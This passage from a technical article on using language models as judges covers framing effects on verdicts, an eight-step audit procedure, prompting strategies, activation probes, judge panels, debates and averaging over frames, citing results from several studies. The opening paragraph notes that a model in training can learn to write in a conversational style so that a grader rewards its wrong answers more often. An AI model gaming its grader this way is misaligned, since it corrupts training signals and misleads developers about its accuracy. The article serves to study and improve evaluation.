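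The effect on training depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If the model trains on the accepted answers, the share of wrong ones in its training data rises from 43% to 50%. If the verdict is a reward of 1 or 0 and the method compares each reward with the average, the effect depends on the gap H − F, which hardly changes (40.5 points against 42.4). But a model in training can learn to change the framing. If writing in a conversational style makes the grader treat an answer as something a speaker said, a wrong answer's chance of a reward rises from 20% to 33%.

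### The procedure and what it costs

The steps below follow from the effects described in earlier sections.

| Step | Effect it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the judgement wanted | Verdicts on writing quality that pass for verdicts on truth | Time to write the question, and a call for each criterion |
| 2. Choose the role that matches it | Different standards for answering, comparing and replying to an objection | A small pilot |
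| 3. Judge in a fresh context | Leniency towards the model's own recent work | Sending the material again, and losing any useful history |
| 4. Hide authorship and earlier scores | Preferences for certain authors, and anchoring | Little, though some labels carry real evidence |
| 5. Run both orders and both polarities | Preference for a position, or for "yes" or "no" | Two calls for a single answer, four for a pair |
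| 6. Allow ties | Winners chosen for trivial reasons | Fewer decisive verdicts |
| 7. Compare with human labels | Unknown threshold and sensitivity | Human time, usually the largest expense |
| 8. Report disagreement between frames | Whatever the other steps have missed | One call per item for each extra frame |

Setting up a judge includes deciding how many questions to ask it at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled that this reply broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked the reply against that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked it against OpenAI's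 whole Model Spec, which contains the rule. The inconsistency grew with the length of the list. Clearer rules and further training of the judge reduced it, but prompts for structured reasoning didn't do so reliably. A long list may contain exceptions that justify some leniency, so the developer should decide which exceptions apply and put them in the same prompt as the rule.

The judge's role should fit the question. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is true should ask the judge whether it is true, because a judge asked to pick the better of two answers can choose a well-written essay even when it considers the question open. To settle a dispute between a model's answer and a user's objection, the developer can show both side by side in a new conversation. A new conversation also helps when a model reviews its own work, since models ranked their own good and bad patches less accurately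 in the conversation that had produced them.

Step 4 sometimes discards real evidence, such as an author's expertise or an earlier score. A developer who wants to use that evidence can combine it with the verdict afterwards, so that the weight it gets is visible.

Reversing the polarity in step 5 means asking both whether an answer is right and whether it is wrong or, for a pair, both which answer is better and which is worse. The simplest way to combine the replies is to keep a verdict if all versions agree and otherwise record a tie or "uncertain". Repeating each prompt to measure ordinary noise doubles the calls again, to eight per pair, but a developer can do this on just a sample.

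For step 7, *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, on Google's Chrome for Developers site, suggests testing a judge on 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. That is enough to catch a judge that is badly wrong. But if 15 of 50 examples are right answers and the judge accepts about three quarters of them, the estimate of H has a margin of error of about 22 points, which is larger than the framing effect in the example above.

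With enough labels, a developer can correct the pass rate by turning the earlier formula round:

p = (pass rate − F) / (H − F).

For the speaker prompt, this gives (0.454 − 0.327) / 0.424, or 30%, which is the true share. If the developer had measured H and F with the statement prompt, the estimate would have been 63%. The labelled examples therefore need exactly the same framing as the real ones.

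AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, reports a correction of this kind, based on modelling how often each judge recognises right and wrong outputs. With five human-labelled datasets for calibration, the largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models. Such a correction can fix a ranking but not a reward or a filtered training set, because it doesn't show which of the accepted answers are wrong.

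Step 8 needs no human labels, so it can use the whole pool. Comparing the verdicts is enough to show that two frames differ, though people still have to judge which frame is right. If 15% of verdicts change between frames, the formula gives a smallest detectable shift of about 15 points for 50 items and 2.4 points for 2,000. A useful report gives the acceptance rate under each frame, the flip rate between frames, and the flip rate when the same prompt is repeated.

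Google's guidance of October 2026 on auditing judges overlaps with this procedure. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it advises teams to score the same output several times to see how stable the judge is, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use several judges. For the comparison with experts, Google recommends measures that correct for chance, so that a lenient judge doesn't look accurate just because most of the answers are right.

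None of these parts, as Lagonsin describes them, compares verdicts under different framings, and stable verdicts over repeated runs don't replace that comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave summaries almost the same ratings when a prompt was repeated, but not when it was reworded. The guidance also suggests having each judge score a single criterion, which keeps good formatting from raising the score for accuracy. This fits Liao and colleagues' findings on long lists of rules.

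### Nine strategies on five judges

*Judging the Judges* compares nine prompting strategies, including the plain prompt, on five judges from 2024 and 2025. The table gives percentage agreement with human labels. The first figure in each cell is for 400 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench, in which people could also declare a tie. The second is for about 200 comparisons from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks more appealing.

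| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
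| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning takes a single call and never lowered agreement. The combined strategy takes two calls and did best on MT-Bench for three judges. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement in the study at a cost of about 0.1 cents per comparison, compared with 1.5 cents for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained little from any strategy on MT-Bench.

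Judging each pair in both orders helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, and the paper advises against it for test sets like LLMBar. That advice depends largely on how the test was scored. When the two orders gave different winners, the software recorded a tie, and on LLMBar a tie always counts as an error. With one order, a judge whose choice depends on position gets about half of those comparisons right by luck, so GPT-4o's 11-point loss would mean that about 22% of its verdicts depended on the order. Those verdicts contained little information even with one order. Running both orders identifies them, so a developer could send those pairs to a person or a stronger judge.

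The largest bias in the study was for formatting. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points over plain prose. On a sample of 30 such pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close to the human rate. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference but did not remove it. Converting all answers to the same format before judging is safer and requires no model calls.

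### Warning the judge, or asking it to reconsider

Warning a judge about a bias takes little effort and can make its verdicts more accurate. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120B and Gemma 4 26B. They also had each judge review its first verdict for bias and then decide again. In one test, only the wrong answer had citations, and they were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time with a plain prompt, 84.4% after reviewing its verdict and 90.6% with a warning. Gemma's figures were 51.0%, 65.6% and 74.8%.

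Reviewing the first verdict improved 20 of 21 results across seven biases and three judges. Whether the prompt described that verdict as Claude's own or another model's made almost no difference, which fits the earlier evidence that stated authorship matters little.

These gains may overstate how much the judges improved. In the tests with citations, confident wording and polished formatting, only the wrong answer had the attractive feature. A judge could therefore have scored perfectly on the citation test by rejecting every answer with a citation. Half of the citations should appear in right answers, so that the test can show whether a warning helps the judge tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes it suspicious of citations. The honesty prompt that Rabbani and colleagues tried mainly had the second kind of effect.

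### Reading the judge's activations

A researcher with access to a judge model can ignore its verdict and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) applies this method to 50 open-weight judges on eight sets of paired answers. The table shows average agreement with human labels, in percent, for six of the sets. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers.

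| Answers | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probe's advantage is large where length predicts the human label and disappears where it doesn't. To test whether the probe had just learned that shorter answers win on LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position, formatting and other surface features before training it. The probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. So a good part of the gain came from surface features, but the activations also contained information about quality that the verdicts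 did not reflect.

The probe learns from human labels which patterns to look for, and the researchers say they have not shown whether the judge used those patterns to reach its verdict. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge "knew" the right answer and gave the wrong one.

The probe also compared well with other uses of the same human labels. With 256 labels, it averaged 68.2% over four of the sets, compared with 61.7% for a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position. On a separate test with 3,349 labels, the probe reached 75.3%. The untouched 24-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0% on that test, and retraining the whole model lowered its score to 65.9%. The retraining used a standard recipe without tuning, so a more careful attempt might have done better.

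A developer can use the method only with a model whose activations are accessible, which rules out judges available only through a company's interface. The method also requires labels from the task at hand. A probe trained on other judges and applied to a new one gained 8 points on LLMBar but lost slightly on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. The probe brought no clear benefit when judges scored single answers against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because no rival answer can win by its length in that format. They traced only position and length biases in the activations, so it is unknown whether a probe would resist a change of role or an authorship label.

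### How many votes a panel contains

If one judge is unreliable, a panel seems an obvious remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The value of such a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

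effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 amount to 9/4.13, or 2.2, effective votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

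Comparing a panel with the best single judge sets a high bar, because a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. It was Qwen3-32B on the main dataset but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would on average. A panel is a reasonable choice for a developer without human labels, but one who has them should probably use them to choose a judge.

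*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar result for small models, where the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Asking one model several times helps even less. When Yang and colleagues formed juries from copies of the same Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors on LLMBar was 0.94 to 0.97, so a jury of any size was worth barely more than one vote. For MiniMax models, the correlation was about 0.7. Errors were still correlated when juries mixed model families.

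This weakens one part of Google's guidance, which suggests that checking whether at least two models agree can help reveal a deteriorating evaluation without immediate human review. Agreement is only weak evidence that an evaluation is still sound, though disagreement is a useful warning sign. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which had leading models judge debates, found that their strong agreement partly reflected shared model families and that their judgements did not reliably match the official scores.

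### Judges that debate each other

Judges can also exchange arguments before they decide. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. Each model scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria. In the debate, the same model played both a strict judge and a lenient judge. The two judges scored a text separately, then read each other's reasons and revised their scores over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

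The table compares the results with human scores, which averaged 3.49 for essays and 4.29 for summaries. Error is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, and ranking is the rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. Each cell gives the figure for essays, then summaries.

| Judges | Error | Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.504 / 0.458 | 3.35 / 3.94 |
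| One strict judge | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.499 / 0.447 | 2.73 / 3.67 |
| One lenient judge | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.478 / 0.417 | 3.57 / 4.23 |
| Two neutral judges, debating | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.451 / 0.447 | 3.25 / 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judge, debating | 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.424 / 0.409 | 2.90 / 3.83 |

A single neutral judge ranked the texts best and needed one call, while each debate needed ten. The strict role without a debate lowered the scores a lot but barely affected the ranking, and that small difference could be chance. It shifted the threshold and left sensitivity about the same, so a developer could correct for it by adding a constant to every score. The debates also made the ranking worse, which adding a constant would not fix.

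Song and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the opposed roles rather than to the exchange of views, which is right for the size of the error. For ranking essays, the exchange did more damage. Debate between two neutral judges lowered performance by 0.053, and giving them opposed roles lowered it by a further 0.027. For ranking summaries, the opposed roles did more damage than the exchange. The pattern also varies by model, and Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest, did better with two neutral debaters than alone.

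Debates between a strict and a lenient judge ended below the midpoint between the two, by 0.25 points for essays and 0.12 for summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that the strict stance dominates, but the essay prompts may have contributed. After the first round, these prompts allowed the strict judge to raise scores that were too harsh, but instructed the lenient judge to lower scores it had given without evidence. The instructions for summaries, where the gap was about half as large, were more even.

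When each judge saw the other's reasons but not its score, the error rose to 1.04 for essays and 0.99 for summaries. So the debates did not go wrong simply because each judge anchored on the other's score.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate makes judges less biased. A judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge decided again, over three rounds. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the two answers or adding that most people preferred one of them. With DeepSeek-V3 in both roles, swapping the answers left 82% of verdicts unchanged before any debate, 72% after one round and 72% after three. The other models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed the same early drop.

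Debate made verdicts less dependable in Ma and colleagues' study. They conclude that it amplifies bias, but their measure also counts verdicts that would have changed if someone had rerun the debate with nothing altered. A debate adds a lot of randomly varying text, and the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so verdicts may have become less repeatable in general. That would lower consistency after every kind of change, and consistency did fall after every kind.

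Debate made GPT-4o mini more consistent when the critic was a model that the researchers had modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 79% before the debate to 83% after three rounds, whereas debating a copy of itself had lowered it to 65%. In another arrangement, a "meta-judge" read the verdicts of several judges that had not exchanged messages, and its consistency stayed within about 2% of a single judge's.

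Debates and panels also require more model calls than a single verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues that a procedure with several roles should be compared with methods that use the same budget without roles, such as repeated answers from one model or a larger judge. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, a debate that used ten calls did worse than a single call.

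### When averaging over frames helps

Averaging a judge's scores over several framings works for the same reason that a panel works, and fails for the same reason. Suppose the error in a score is b + e, where b is the same under every frame and e varies from frame to frame with an average of zero and a variance of v. If the values of e are independent, the expected squared error after averaging over m frames is

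b² + v/m.

More frames shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

Judging a pair of answers in both orders cancels bias best, because a preference for the first position helps each answer once. If a judge gives the first answer one extra point, that point cancels exactly when the scores from both orders are combined. Asking a question and its opposite likewise cancels a lean towards "yes", provided the lean is equally strong on both questions.

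A judge's preference for longer answers doesn't change when the answers swap places, so averaging over both orders can't remove it. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments, averaging raised agreement with human labels on most sets but lowered it on LLMBar, from 48.3% to 45.6%. The preference for a position had made some verdicts random, and some of those happened to be right. Once averaging removed that preference, the judges chose the longer, worse answer more consistently.

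Averaging is harder to justify when there is no reason to think the truth lies between the frames. In the example at the start of this section, the statement prompt accepts 32% of the pool and the speaker prompt accepts 45%. Their average of 39% is further from the true 30% than the statement prompt's 32%. With human labels, the developer can choose the better frame or correct the rate for either one.

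The formula for effective votes can be applied to frames instead of judges to decide whether to add a second frame. If the errors under two frames have a correlation of 0.9 on a labelled sample, the second frame adds about a twentieth of a vote and isn't worth the extra calls. If the correlation is 0.2, it adds two thirds of a vote. When the errors tend to go in opposite directions, as they do for a judge that favours one position, the correlation is negative and the two frames together count as more than two independent votes.
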